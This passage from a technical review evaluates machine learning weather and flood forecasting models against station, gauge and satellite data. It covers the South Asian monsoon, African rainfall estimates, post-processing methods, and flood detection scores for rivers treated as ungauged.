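| Temperature near the ground, against WeatherNext 2, in 2024 | Airport stations left out of training | Up to 30% |
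| Temperature near the ground, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, in 2024 | Airport stations left out of training | Up to 40% |
| Rain, against WeatherNext 2 and the physics-based ensemble, in 2024 | Satellite-based estimates | Up to 60% |
| The same | US radar | Up to 30% |
| The same | Rain gauges | Up to 10% |

The first row is a reasonably fair comparison, because both models learned from ECMWF's analysis. Its result corresponds to about six hours of extra lead time at the same accuracy. The second row compares WeatherNext 3 with the ensemble version of ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). It covers only six weeks, and each model was scored against its own version of the analysis, produced with a different regridding method. For weather near the ground, the differences between these versions accounted for part of WeatherNext 3's advantage, but it still led on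 most variables after Rasp, Babenko and colleagues allowed for them.

The temperature results are more independent, since they use thermometer readings that were not used in training. But the competing models were not trained on station data, and their forecasts had no post-processing except a correction for elevation. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues cite studies in which post-processing improved the CRPS by up to 20%, so some of WeatherNext 3's advantage would disappear in a country with local records good enough for post-processing. A country without such records has more to gain from a model that can apply what it learned from distant stations.

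The test gives only limited evidence that WeatherNext 3 can do this. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues withheld a random 5% of about 5,000 airport stations, or roughly 250. The model also trained on about 15,000 other stations, mainly in Europe and North America, so many of the withheld airports probably had close neighbours in the training data. Withholding every station in a country or mountain range would be a harder and more relevant test.

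An early version had strong biases in poorly observed areas such as the Andes and the Himalayas. The developers added 2,000 artificial stations an hour at random locations, filled with values from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational data. This greatly reduced the biases without harming results at the withheld stations, but where there are no real stations, the station head again learns from a model's estimate. The developers also discarded training readings that differed from ERA5 by more than 5 °C. If ERA5 were 6 °C too cool in an unmonitored valley, this filter would reject accurate readings from a new thermometer there.

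For rain, the advantage shrinks from 60% to 10% as the ground truth becomes more independent of the training data, which included the satellite estimates. Circularity is probably one cause. Another is that errors in gauge readings hide real differences between models, and the gauge comparison also used daily totals instead of six-hour ones. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues scored specific rainfall thresholds only up to 4 millimetres in six hours, because heavier rain was too rare for a reliable result, so flood rain remains largely untested. Their cyclone comparison found small but consistent gains in track and intensity over WeatherNext 2, but it counted only storms that occurred and that both models had predicted, so it doesn't measure missed storms or false alarms.

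### The South Asian monsoon

India has far more weather instruments than most tropical countries, which makes it a good place to check such scores. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, tested seven machine learning models there: NVIDIA's FourCastNet and a later version of it, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, GenCast, Aurora, and the single-forecast version of AIFS. They compared temperature and wind forecasts for 2022 with readings from 458 India Meteorological Department stations. They checked rain forecasts against the department's gridded data, which comes from up to 6,995 gauges, and cloud forecasts against images from an Indian satellite.

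The models disagreed even when they started from the same ERA5 state. One day into forecasts started on 15 July 2022, at the height of the monsoon, they were typically 1 to 2 °C colder than ERA5 over the plains of northern India and warmer than ERA5 over the Western Ghats, the mountains along the west coast. These errors would occur even if ERA5 were perfect.

Errors against the stations were larger still. For temperature and both wind directions, the models' average absolute error was 15 to 45% higher than against ERA5, and about double at 15 days. A model with an error of 2 °C against ERA5 would have an error of 2.3 to 2.9 °C against stations, or about 4 °C if the 2 °C error occurred at 15 days.

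Models tended to score best against the data they were trained on. Six of the seven generally had their smallest errors against ERA5. Aurora, the exception, was trained on a mixture of sources and was closest to ECMWF's high-resolution data. GraphCast was closest to ERA5 for the first day and to the high-resolution data after that, probably because its developers had adjusted it using five years of those data. Against the stations, AIFS and Aurora were best for temperature, FourCastNet and GraphCast for east–west wind, and AIFS for north–south wind.

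Only GraphCast, GenCast and AIFS were in this test. Their forecasts of total daily rainfall over India one day ahead agreed well with the gauges throughout the season, although they were slightly too wet. Local errors partly cancelled out in the national totals, with too little rain forecast over the Western Ghats and too much over central India. In the southern state of Kerala, all three models missed an episode of extreme rain in late July, even one day ahead.

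All three models also produced too much light rain and too few days with more than 50 millimetres. GraphCast had a notable shortfall in heavy rain in all four regions that Gupta and colleagues examined, yet it had the lowest average error one day ahead in each region in 2024. AIFS came closest to the observed frequency of heavy rain. A service that chose its model by average error would have picked GraphCast, the least suitable of the three for flood warnings unless the service corrected it first.

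The training data are a likelier cause of the missing heavy rain than flaws in the gauges, because the models' rainfall distributions closely matched ERA5's, and ERA5 used no rainfall measurements from India. Gauge flaws probably don't explain the shortage. Gupta and colleagues suggest that wind, splashing and gaps in the network made the gauges record too little rain. That could account for the models' slight excess in the national totals, but it would make a shortage of heavy rain look smaller than it was. Gridding smooths out peaks by interpolating between gauges, but India has little more than one gauge for every 25-kilometre box, so some boxes may keep the sharper extremes of a single point.

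The satellite comparison involved only AIFS, the one model that predicted cloud cover. On the day that Gupta and colleagues show in detail, AIFS reproduced the broad cloud pattern well but missed finer features over central India. Its average errors were largest in the north. The satellite infers cloud cover from cloud tops and may miss lower layers, which could explain some of the disagreement.

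During a heatwave in Delhi in May 2022, AIFS underpredicted the peak temperature by 5 °C because its six-hourly output missed the hottest part of the afternoon. For cyclones Tauktae and Yaas in May 2021, GenCast's forecasts from seven days before landfall showed both storms staying away from India. Four days before landfall, almost all the single forecasts and most ensemble members showed the storms reaching the correct states, though two storms are far too few to rank the models.

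### Does the physics-based forecast show the same gap?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that benchmarks built on reanalysis can overstate forecast skill. The gap of 15 to 45% supports this, but it doesn't show that machine learning models are worse than physics-based ones. Part of the gap comes from instrument errors and from comparing a point with a grid-box average, which would worsen any forecast's score. They give no matching percentage for the physics-based forecast, so comparing the two kinds of model requires other evidence.

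Random mismatch between point and grid could explain the larger error against stations at short lead times. Suppose a forecast one day ahead has a typical error of 1.5 °C against the reanalysis, and the station differs randomly from its grid box by another 1.5 °C. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the error against the station is 2.1 °C, or 41% more, which is within the range that Gupta and colleagues found. By day 15 the forecast error might be 3 °C, which would make the error against the station 3.4 °C, only 12% more. Random mismatch should therefore matter less at longer lead times, as Ben Bouallegue and colleagues found for rain in Europe. In India the gap grew instead, so something else must have contributed, such as the models drifting near the ground or the two averages covering different places and hours.

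Wessel and colleagues tested both kinds of model directly, though only for record heat. In the operational analysis, 39 to 45% of record temperatures were higher than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had forecast. At 5,778 stations worldwide, the share was 62 to 63%. For two machine learning ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, it was 9 to 21% in the analysis and 50 to 52% at the stations. Both kinds of model thus looked much worse against stations, and the machine learning models' lead was much smaller. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's advantage in predicting whether a record would occur fell from 24% against the analysis to 10% against stations. Random mismatch would shrink even a real advantage, so the drop doesn't prove that the larger figure was wrong.

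*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared wind forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and its machine learning ensemble, AIFS, at 9,246 stations from July to November 2025. Before post-processing, the physics-based ensemble was substantially better at every lead time from 1 to 15 days. Its grid is finer than the 30-kilometre grid of AIFS, which probably gave it an advantage at individual stations. After post-processing, the gap was much smaller and mostly significant only at short lead times. A weather service with past station readings could therefore correct most of the machine learning model's weakness. The results are least informative about places without such readings, because the study began with 16,367 stations and kept only those with data missing on no more than 5% of dates.

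Forecast accuracy also depends on terrain. Haiden (2026), in slides on ECMWF's forecasts, mapped station errors in night-time temperature forecasts made five days ahead during one northern winter. AIFS was better than the physics-based model in some areas but worse in complex mountain terrain. In highland countries such as Rwanda and Nepal, a model with a low average error worldwide may therefore still forecast poorly for the valleys where people live.

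Results against analyses and against observations can also conflict when a centre upgrades its physics-based model. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that an upgrade in November 2024 improved most scores but had mixed effects in the tropics, especially against analyses. ECMWF chose a version that balanced results against analyses with results against observations. The upgrade also added temperature readings from weather stations to the main atmospheric analysis, which should bring the analysis closer to measured temperatures where stations report.

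ECMWF now evaluates new versions of AIFS against both analyses and observations. Its *Scorecard* for the second version of the single forecast, covering January to March 2026, has separate results for the tropics as a whole and for Europe, North America, East Asia, and Australia and New Zealand, but none for Africa or South Asia. To find out how the model performs at its own stations, a weather service in either region has to store the forecasts and score them itself. If a model trains on station readings, the service also needs to keep some stations out of the training data.

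## Comparisons with satellite rainfall estimates over Africa

Africa has too few rain gauges to check forecasts across the continent, so researchers often use satellite rainfall estimates as the ground truth. In September 2026, Nath and colleagues published such a comparison of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with three Google DeepMind models: GraphCast, which makes a single forecast, and two ensembles, GenCast and FGN (Functional Generative Network), the model behind WeatherNext 2. DeepMind trained all three on ERA5 and ECMWF's operational data, not on satellite rainfall estimates, so the test is less circular than scoring them against ERA5. Google's charitable arm funded the work and, according to the paper, had no role in its design or analysis, although Nath and colleagues thank GenCast's lead author for feedback on the design.

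### How satellites estimate rainfall

Satellite rainfall estimates are based on indirect evidence from clouds. Infrared sensors measure the temperature of cloud tops, and in the tropics very cold tops usually belong to tall storm clouds. Satellites that stay above one point on the equator supply infrared images around the clock. Microwave sensors give more direct evidence of rain because they respond to the water and ice inside a cloud, but the satellites that carry them pass over any one place only occasionally. Rain gauge measurements then help correct the totals. Nath and colleagues used three rainfall products that combine these data differently.

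IMERG, from the American and Japanese space agencies, estimates rainfall every half hour on a grid of about 11 kilometres. Between microwave satellite passes, the algorithm moves the last estimate along with the clouds and blends in infrared data. The most accurate version appears three and a half months later, after an adjustment towards monthly gauge totals, which corrects the month as a whole rather than each day separately. Walz, Knippertz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics-based vs. data-driven 24-hour probabilistic forecasts of precipitation* that the strength of this correction depends on how many gauges a region has.

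RFEv2, which the US weather agency NOAA produces for famine early warning, combines infrared and microwave data with daily gauge reports that countries exchange internationally. According to *Validation of the CHIRPS satellite rainfall estimates over eastern Africa* (Dinku, Funk and colleagues, 2018), only about 18 gauges per country report this way, while the national archives of Ethiopia and Tanzania held usable records from about 500 and 600 stations respectively.

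CHIRPS, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the US Geological Survey, starts from a map of average rainfall. For each five-day period, it uses infrared images to estimate rainfall as a percentage of normal, then multiplies the average by that percentage. If the average is 20 millimetres and the estimate is 150% of normal, the result is 30 millimetres. CHIRPS then adjusts this total using nearby gauges and divides it among the five days according to how long cold cloud covered the location on each day. When Dinku and colleagues compared CHIRPS with gauges in Ethiopia and Tanzania, it estimated rainfall over ten-day periods much better than it detected rain on a particular day.

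Infrared estimates can miss rain from low, warm clouds. Such rain is common along coasts and on mountains. In Tanzania, a close relative of RFEv2 that uses no microwave data showed zero rain for some ten-day periods in which gauges collected more than 100 millimetres. Nath and colleagues' three products all use infrared images and some of the same gauges, although the paper describes them as independent. CHIRPS also relies on an older NASA satellite product to calibrate its infrared step. Agreement between the three products is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three separate gauge networks would be.

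### Correcting every model before comparing them

A raw forecast can score badly because it contains little information about the coming weather, or because it expresses good information on the wrong scale. Post-processing can correct only the scale. Weather services routinely correct physics-based forecasts before publishing them, so a comparison of raw output tests forecasts that few users receive. It also favours machine learning models trained on the error measure used in the comparison.

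Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, simulated 10,000 cases and expressed the same forecast information in four ways, for example as the average expected outcome or as a value that the outcome would exceed only 10% of the time. The four forecasts were equally informative, but their root mean square errors ranged from 7.58 to 12.46. After the same statistical correction, all four had a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of 3.52.

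The correction they used, isotonic distributional regression, turns a single number into a full set of probabilities. Its founding paper is *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019). The method makes one assumption, that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of heavy rain. Suppose a service has six past forecasts and wants the chance of more than 10 millimetres:

| Forecast (mm) | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 30 |
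|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did more than 10 mm fall? | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Estimated chance | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The program first sets each chance to 0% or 100%, according to what happened. The chances for the forecasts of 8 and 12 millimetres then break the rule, because the lower forecast has the higher chance, so the program gives both forecasts the average, 50%. It repeats this for every rainfall amount to produce a complete probability distribution for each forecast. Real applications use thousands of cases, so the estimates are less crude than in this example.

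The corrected score depends only on the order of the forecasts. A model that always predicts half the true rainfall gets the same corrected score as one that predicts the right amount. The score therefore measures how well a model could perform after correction, and a service that uses the raw output won't get that performance.

The correction also splits the CRPS into three parts. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) gives the general method, and Nath and colleagues use it with climatology as the reference:

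CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

- miscalibration = CRPS − corrected CRPS
- discrimination = CRPS of climatology − corrected CRPS
- uncertainty = CRPS of climatology

Suppose a raw forecast has a CRPS of 4.0 millimetres, its corrected version 3.0 and climatology 3.5. Miscalibration is then 1.0, discrimination 0.5 and uncertainty 3.5, and the raw forecast's CRPS is 1.0 − 0.5 + 3.5 = 4.0. The raw forecast is worse than climatology, but it distinguishes wet days from dry ones well enough to beat climatology once a service has corrected it.

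Gneiting and colleagues fitted and scored the correction on the same data, which makes the result slightly optimistic. Nath and colleagues avoided this by dividing 2020 to 2025 into three two-year blocks and scoring each block with a correction fitted only to the other two.

Any one place gets little heavy rain in four years, so the researchers pooled all the grid cells in each climate zone, using a standard classification based on temperature and rainfall. This gives many more cases, but it assumes that a given forecast means the same thing throughout a zone. They warn that this assumption is weakest where the climate changes over short distances, as in the Ethiopian Highlands and the Rift Valley. For the three ensembles, they corrected the average of the members, which worked better than correcting the full ensemble and took less computing.

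### A gain of about 5%, in some places

The machine learning models beat the physics-based ensemble with all three ground truths in wet areas and months, which Nath and colleagues define as those averaging at least 1 millimetre of rain a day. In drier areas and months, the results depended on which ground truth was used. The values below are differences in corrected CRPS, converted to millimetres a day.

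| | IMERG | RFEv2 | CHIRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet areas: machine learning models' lead over IFS | 0.17 | About 0.08 | About 0.08 |
| Dry areas | Negligible differences between models | Negligible differences between models | All models worse than climatology, GraphCast by the least |
| All areas | Machine learning models ahead of IFS | No significant difference | Only GraphCast better than climatology |

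The machine learning models had a smaller lead with RFEv2 and CHIRPS than with IMERG, but the physics-based ensemble's lead over climatology was also about half as large with those two products. Errors in the estimates may hide some of every model's skill, so the smaller lead doesn't necessarily mean that the machine learning models are less useful than the comparison with IMERG indicates.

The main result is a median gain of about 5% over IFS. In the invented example, a 5% gain would lower the corrected CRPS from 3.0 to 2.85 and increase the lead over climatology by 30%, from 0.5 to 0.65.

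The 5% comes from GraphCast and FGN forecasts for 2024 and 2025, and counts only grid cells where the difference from IFS was statistically significant at the 10% level. The excluded cells mostly had small differences, so the typical gain across Africa is probably lower. With IMERG, the difference was significant in more than half of the cells in most seasons and at most lead times. With CHIRPS, it was significant in about a quarter of the cells for forecasts up to five days ahead, and in fewer after that. About a tenth of the cells would be expected to show a significant difference by chance even if the models were equally good everywhere.

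Even among the cells that passed, the middle half of the results with CHIRPS ranged from losses of roughly 25% to gains of up to 30% during February to May and October to January. With IMERG and RFEv2, the middle half mostly lay between gains of 2.5% and 7.5% during February to September.

The regional maps use IMERG, the most favourable to machine learning of the three products. The gain in the Congo Basin was only 3 to 5%, but it held in every season and at every lead time. Eastern and southern Africa gained 7 to 10% from October to May. The largest gain, more than 15%, was around Cameroon and Gabon for forecasts one day ahead from June to September, but fell to between 2 and 5% at longer lead times. The Sahel and the Ethiopian Highlands had slight losses in some seasons, most of them indistinguishable from chance.

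June to September, the main rainy season in much of West Africa, was the hardest period for every model. The physics-based ensemble outperformed climatology for the first five to seven days. The machine learning models did so until about day seven when compared with RFEv2 and CHIRPS, and for longer when compared with IMERG. Large, organised storm systems bring much of the region's rain, and global models represent them poorly, both in the starting state and in the forecast.

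After correction, GraphCast's single forecast was almost as good as FGN's ensemble, although FGN had significant gains in more places at longer lead times. This near-equality holds only for individual grid cells. A flood forecaster needs to know whether heavy rain will fall across a whole river basin at once, which can be estimated from ensemble members because each one is a complete map of the weather, but not from separate probabilities for each cell.

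### High ground

According to the abstract, IFS performs better in dry, high areas because its finer grid represents the effect of mountains on rainfall. But the detailed results show this advantage only in dry cells above 2,000 metres, and only with RFEv2 and CHIRPS. In wet cells above 2,000 metres, there was no meaningful difference with IMERG, and IFS was slightly better with RFEv2 for forecasts less than seven days ahead. With CHIRPS, the IFS score in these wet cells improved sharply between days five and seven and then worsened, probably because of the small number of cells and flaws in CHIRPS.

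Nath and colleagues suggest that the 9-kilometre IFS grid captures the sinking air that keeps some places dry, but is too coarse to capture the storm clouds that bring rain. This explanation is also uncertain, because IFS used a grid of about 18 kilometres until June 2023, and three of its five years in the study came from that coarser version.

Satellite estimates are unreliable on many mountains. Dinku and colleagues found that they agreed well with gauges in the highlands of northern Ethiopia but poorly south of the Rift Valley and in Rwanda. Errors in the ground truth make differences between models look smaller, so models that appear tied on high ground may not be equally good there. For a highland country, the continental 5% is of little use without a check against local gauges.

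### When the ground truth chooses the winner

With CHIRPS as the reference, only GraphCast beat climatology over Africa as a whole. A service that used only CHIRPS might therefore conclude that GraphCast was the only model worth adopting. If it used IMERG instead, it would find all three machine learning models ahead of IFS, and with RFEv2 it would find no significant difference.

The CHIRPS result comes from dry areas, where GraphCast's corrected CRPS was worse than climatology's by about 0.02 millimetres a day and the other models' scores were worse by 0.36 to 0.48. Suppose half of a region is wet and every model beats climatology there by 0.2 millimetres a day. A model that loses to climatology by 0.4 in the dry half would be worse by 0.1 over the whole region, while one that loses by 0.02 would be better by 0.09. The models' ranking over the whole region would depend only on their scores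 in the dry half.

One likely cause is that CHIRPS calculates its satellite-based estimate as a percentage of average rainfall, so the estimate is always zero where the average is zero, whatever the clouds look like. In a cell where CHIRPS never records rain, climatology has a perfect score, and any forecast that gives any chance of rain does worse. Nath and colleagues suggest that GraphCast, as a single forecast, predicts no rain more readily than an ensemble, whose average is zero only if every member is dry. GraphCast may therefore have matched a quirk of CHIRPS without being better at forecasting rain.

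This explanation is plausible but incomplete. GraphCast was trained on squared error, which encourages forecasts of light rain when the outcome is uncertain, and it forecast too much light rain in the Indian comparison. Dinku and colleagues also found the opposite fault in CHIRPS, too many rain events in areas that are very dry but not completely dry. The losses of 0.36 to 0.48 are also oddly large. Dry cells average less than 1 millimetre of rain a day, so a forecast of no rain would have an average error below 1 millimetre. Pooling may have contributed, because a correction fitted to a whole climate zone can assign a chance of rain to cells where local climatology correctly assigns none. Station readings from the dry areas could help separate these causes, but the study used none directly.

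Nath and colleagues used version 2 of CHIRPS. Funk, Peterson and colleagues (2026) have since described a newer version in *The Climate Hazards Center Infrared Precipitation with Stations, Version 3*. Repeating the analysis with the new data would show how much the result depends on the version used.

### Models that change during the test

Developers adjusted the machine learning models using ECMWF data from 2016 to 2022, which overlaps with the first three years of the comparison. A model may do better on weather included in its training data. The overlap doesn't explain the 5% figure, which is based on 2024 and 2025, but it could affect the averages grouped by rainfall and elevation. Those averages also cover different years for different models, since FGN forecasts begin in 2022 and IFS forecasts for 2023 are missing.

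The changes to IFS probably matter more. Nath and colleagues held out 2024 and 2025 together, so they corrected IFS in those years using a correction learned from 2020 to 2022, when the ensemble still had its coarser grid. That correction may not suit the newer version, which could explain part of the machine learning models' lead. Cooper, Nath and colleagues (2025) had a similar mismatch between training and test years in *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa*, so they consider their reported gains from post-processing a probable lower bound.

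Upgrades can also harm machine learning models, because most of them start from ECMWF's analysis. Before an IFS upgrade in 2026, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (*Farewell to the external AI models*, 2026) tested several models with the old and new analyses over two months. The physics-based forecast improved, but GraphCast, Aurora and an earlier version of AIFS, which had all been adjusted to the older operational data, became less accurate. ECMWF stopped running GraphCast and the other outside models in real time. The published scores were for the northern hemisphere, so the effect on African rainfall is unknown, but a gain measured in 2024 and 2025 may not last after a later change in the analysis.

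### Other evaluations in Africa

Cooper and colleagues show that post-processing can change whether a model beats climatology. Over East Africa, the raw physics-based ensemble became worse than climatology after two to three days for daily rainfall, and in less than one day for six-hour totals. With the most effective corrections towards IMERG, it beat climatology for all seven days tested. GraphCast and FuXi, another machine learning model, also did so after isotonic regression. The three corrected models had similar average scores, which suggests that correcting a forecast matters more in this region than choosing between these models.

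The researchers tried three kinds of correction. Quantile mapping, which replaces each forecast amount with the observed amount that is equally rare, improved the raw physics-based forecasts, but less than the other methods did. For isotonic regression, they pooled cells mainly by elevation because separate corrections for each cell gave poor results. The third correction was a neural network that takes several weather variables from the physics-based ensemble and generates 1,000 possible rainfall maps on an ordinary desktop computer. GraphCast with isotonic regression had a slightly better average over the whole region, mainly because of its results over the Congo rainforest, Sudan and South Sudan. That average weights every square kilometre equally, regardless of population, and the physics-based ensemble with the neural network was better in the more densely populated areas of Kenya, Ethiopia,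 Eritrea and Uganda.

Some of these differences may be temporary. The main test covered one year, and GraphCast's results over the Indian Ocean were not repeated in a second year. Cooper and colleagues also suspect that IMERG is wrong over swamps and parts of South Sudan, where forecasts scored badly even after correction. They propose adding gauges that IMERG doesn't use.

Walz and colleagues tested one-day rainfall forecasts for northern tropical Africa from 2011 to 2019. Weather systems often cross the region in a regular way, so some of their statistical models predicted local rain from rain that had fallen one to three days earlier in places where it tends to come first. These simple models did about as well as ECMWF's post-processed ensemble. A neural network with isotonic correction clearly outperformed both, and combining it with the physics-based forecast improved results slightly.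 A new global model should therefore have to outperform a local method that needs little computing power, as well as IFS. However, IMERG supplied both the network's training data and the ground truth, so researchers would need to test the network against independent gauges to see how much of its lead came from learning IMERG's errors.

### Heavy rain

Nath and colleagues scored forecasts across all rainfall amounts, and most days bring little or no rain. They expect the gains to hold for heavy rain because isotonic regression calibrates the probability at every threshold. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this, because two models can both give well-calibrated probabilities of flood rain while neither distinguishes the days that will bring it from the days that won't.

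Some support comes from *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, which applied the same correction worldwide and then scored only the part of the range above high thresholds. For most kinds of extreme weather, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than ECMWF's single physics-based forecast, and the ranking changed little as the threshold rose. But the ground truth was ERA5 on the coarse WeatherBench 2 grid, which smooths away most local downpours.

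*Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG* (Sagna, Lguensat and Diatta, 2026) compares ERA5's rainfall with IMERG's in West Africa on days with at least 40 millimetres in an 11-kilometre cell. It uses the critical success index, which divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. Even after statistical correction, ERA5 scored only 0.14. The two datasets disagree about where most of the heavy rain fell, even though ERA5 uses observations from the day itself. This matters for machine learning models because they learned their rainfall from ERA5.

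Post-processing can make forecasts less likely to predict the heavy rain that warnings are meant for. Cooper and colleagues tested a neural network that underestimated the frequency of rain above about 80 millimetres a day by more than the raw physics-based ensemble did. Adding quantile mapping corrected the frequency of heavy rain but worsened the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

*Predicting East Africa’s rainfall extremes with calibrated, hybrid physical and AI systems* adjusts forecasts to give the probability that rainfall will exceed a chosen threshold. In its case studies, systems that combine a physics-based forecast with machine learning improved on the physics-based forecasts at higher thresholds. The evaluation used both rain gauges and satellite estimates. The results support using machine learning to correct physics-based forecasts, which is different from replacing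 them.

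## Flood forecasts tested on rivers treated as ungauged

Unlike a rain gauge, which measures rain at a single point, a river gauge measures water that has drained from the whole area upstream. But only a few per cent of the world's river basins have a river gauge, and richer countries tend to have longer public records. To estimate how well a model forecasts rivers without gauges, researchers can train it on some gauged rivers and score its forecasts on others whose data they withheld. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) used this design to test the model behind Flood Hub, Google's public flood forecasting website.

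### Hiding rivers from the model

Google's model predicts a river's average flow for each day up to a week ahead. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries information forward from one day to the next, so it can learn slow effects such as soil becoming saturated. It takes in a year of past weather followed by the weather forecast, all averaged over the river's basin, along with fixed facts about the basin, such as its size and elevation. The weather data come from ECMWF's forecasts, a reanalysis of land conditions called ERA5-Land, the satellite product IMERG and a rain gauge analysis from NOAA. The model doesn't use measurements of the river's flow as an input, so it can run where no gauge exists.

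The training data came from 5,680 gauges, with an average of about 27 years of records each. The researchers divided the gauges at random into ten groups, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group once. They also kept training and test periods at least a year apart, because the model takes the previous year of weather as input.

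They compared the results with the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a physics-based system that ECMWF runs for the European Union's emergency service. GloFAS had an advantage because its developers had adjusted it to records from 1,144 of the 4,089 gauges in the comparison. Repeating that adjustment with some gauges hidden would have taken too much computing. The comparison used GloFAS's estimates of the current day's flow because no full archive of its past forecasts existed.

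### A lead over GloFAS

Hydrologists describe floods by return period. A five-year flood is a flow that the river reaches about once every five years on average. They call the hit rate recall, and the share of warnings that were right precision, which is 1 minus the false alarm ratio. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that catches 40% of floods, and is right in 20% of its warnings, has an F1 score of 0.27.

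For same-day estimates, Google's model had a higher F1 score than GloFAS at 70% of gauges for two-year floods and 60% for five-year floods. For ten-year floods, it scored higher at 49% of gauges, the same at 27% and lower at 24%. Its forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates, or more reliable, for floods with return periods of up to five years.

Both models' scores were modest. For five-year floods, the Google model's average F1 score ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific, while GloFAS's ranged from 0.15 in South America to 0.32 in Europe. Google's model was significantly better than GloFAS on every continent and for every return period tested, except for one-year floods in Africa and five-year and ten-year floods in Asia.

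### What counts as a correct flood forecast

Nearing and colleagues counted a hit when the predicted and measured flows each crossed a flood threshold within two days of each other. They calculated the threshold for predicted flows from the model's past output and the threshold for measured flows from the gauge. Suppose a river's five-year flood is 1,000 cubic metres per second, but the model always predicts half the true flow. The model's five-year threshold is then 500, so a prediction of 520 counts as a forecast of a five-year flood. This makes sense for an ungauged river, where the only available threshold comes from the model's output. But a model can score well this way even if it gets the amount of water wrong.

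In *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) rescored the same output under stricter rules. They applied the measured threshold to both flows and required both to cross it on the same day. They also scored larger floods, pooling all the rivers because each one has so few.

| Return period | Hit rate, original rules | False alarm ratio, original rules | Hit rate, stricter rules | False alarm ratio, stricter rules |
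|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 68% | 6% | 93% |
| 50 years | 21% | 79% | 5% | 98% |
| 100 years | 14% | 83% | 6% | 99% |

The stricter rules can unfairly penalize good forecasts. Weather data follow days in universal time, while gauges often follow local days, so a well-forecast flood can appear on the wrong date and count as both a miss and a false alarm. Requiring the same day reduced the median F1 score for five-year floods from about 0.42 to below 0.20, even with the original thresholds. However, a two-day allowance hides timing errors that matter on rivers that rise within hours.

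Another reason the figures for the largest floods are uncertain is that the size of a 100-year flood has to be extrapolated from about 27 years of data per gauge, and only about 260 of the 5,065 rivers had a flood that large. Even so, the model missed 86% of these floods under the original rules, so a weather service has little reason to rely on it for the rarest floods. Li and colleagues found that the model outperformed GloFAS under both kinds of threshold, but they point out that many services use models adjusted to local rivers, which often do better than global ones.

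The choice of threshold strongly affects the scores of ECMWF's machine learning flood model. *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) tested the model at 2,003 gauges from 2021 to 2024, requiring forecasts to match the day exactly. For five-year floods, the hit rate was 14% and the false alarm ratio 14% with separate thresholds, compared with 35% and 63% with measured thresholds. In the paper's results, the model caught no floods with return periods of 20 years or more under either rule, although the paper's conclusion mentions a hit rate of about one-third for 50-year floods.

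### Do hidden rivers resemble ungauged ones?

When researchers hide gauges at random, the training data may still include another gauge a few kilometres upstream. The data then contain much more information about the hidden river than they would about a river in a country with no gauges. Nearing and colleagues therefore ran three stricter tests, hiding all gauges in entire river systems, continents or climate zones.

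Withholding a whole river system from training removes every other record of the same water. Withholding a continent also removes neighbouring rivers, which is closer to the situation of a country that shares no data. But a model that has never trained on African rivers may still have learned from South American ones with a similar climate. Withholding all rivers in one of 13 climate zones prevents this and tests whether the model can extrapolate to unfamiliar conditions.

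In the climate test, Google's model forecast for climate zones it had not trained on, and GloFAS performed about as well on some measures, according to the study's preprint, *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (2023). The comparison favored GloFAS, which kept its own adjustments in those zones, but it still suggests that much of the Google model's lead depends on training in similar climates. The published results of these stricter tests use measures of flow over the whole year, not hit rates for floods, so they don't show how many more floods the model would miss in an unfamiliar climate.

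In all of these tests, researchers withheld river records but left the model its weather data. For a hidden gauge in Germany, those rainfall and temperature inputs still benefit from a dense network of weather stations. A river in Chad that has never had a gauge usually has poor weather inputs as well, so the tests probably overstate how well the model works on such rivers. Taccari and colleagues found larger differences between ERA5-Land's rainfall and ECMWF's forecast rainfall in Africa and South America than in Europe and North America, and their model had its lowest median score in Africa.

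Gauged rivers may also differ from ungauged ones in ways that no split of the data can reveal, because agencies have reasons to put gauges near cities, dams and roads. The comparison with GloFAS left out basins smaller than 500 square kilometres, where floods tend to rise fastest.

Nearing and colleagues tried to predict forecast quality from maps of climate, terrain and land use. Their statistical program predicted with about 73% accuracy whether the Google model would score above or below its average on a given river. It was much worse at predicting whether Google's model or GloFAS would be better, and wrongly favoured Google's in 70% of the places where GloFAS was better. A service choosing between the two for an ungauged river would therefore need some local measurements, even if only from a temporary gauge.

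Too few gauges have current records to repeat the test properly. Taccari and colleagues trained ECMWF's model on 18,588 gauges but tested it only on later years at gauges used in training. The number of gauges with available data falls sharply after 2015, and withholding some of the rest from training would have left too small a sample. Google's model had the better overall flow score at 57% of the 1,218 gauges that both models cover. That result is weak evidence about ungauged rivers, because ECMWF's model had trained on earlier records from all of those gauges.

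### Newer versions and current use

Google has since developed a second version of its model, which also uses GraphCast's weather forecasts as input. Gauch (2026), in *AI for Global Hydrologic Modeling & Inundation Mapping*, cites a preprint by Cohen and colleagues that describes it. The two versions need to be compared with care, because the new one may have trained on more gauges. If so, it had local records for some rivers that were withheld from the old version, and part of any improvement comes from those records.

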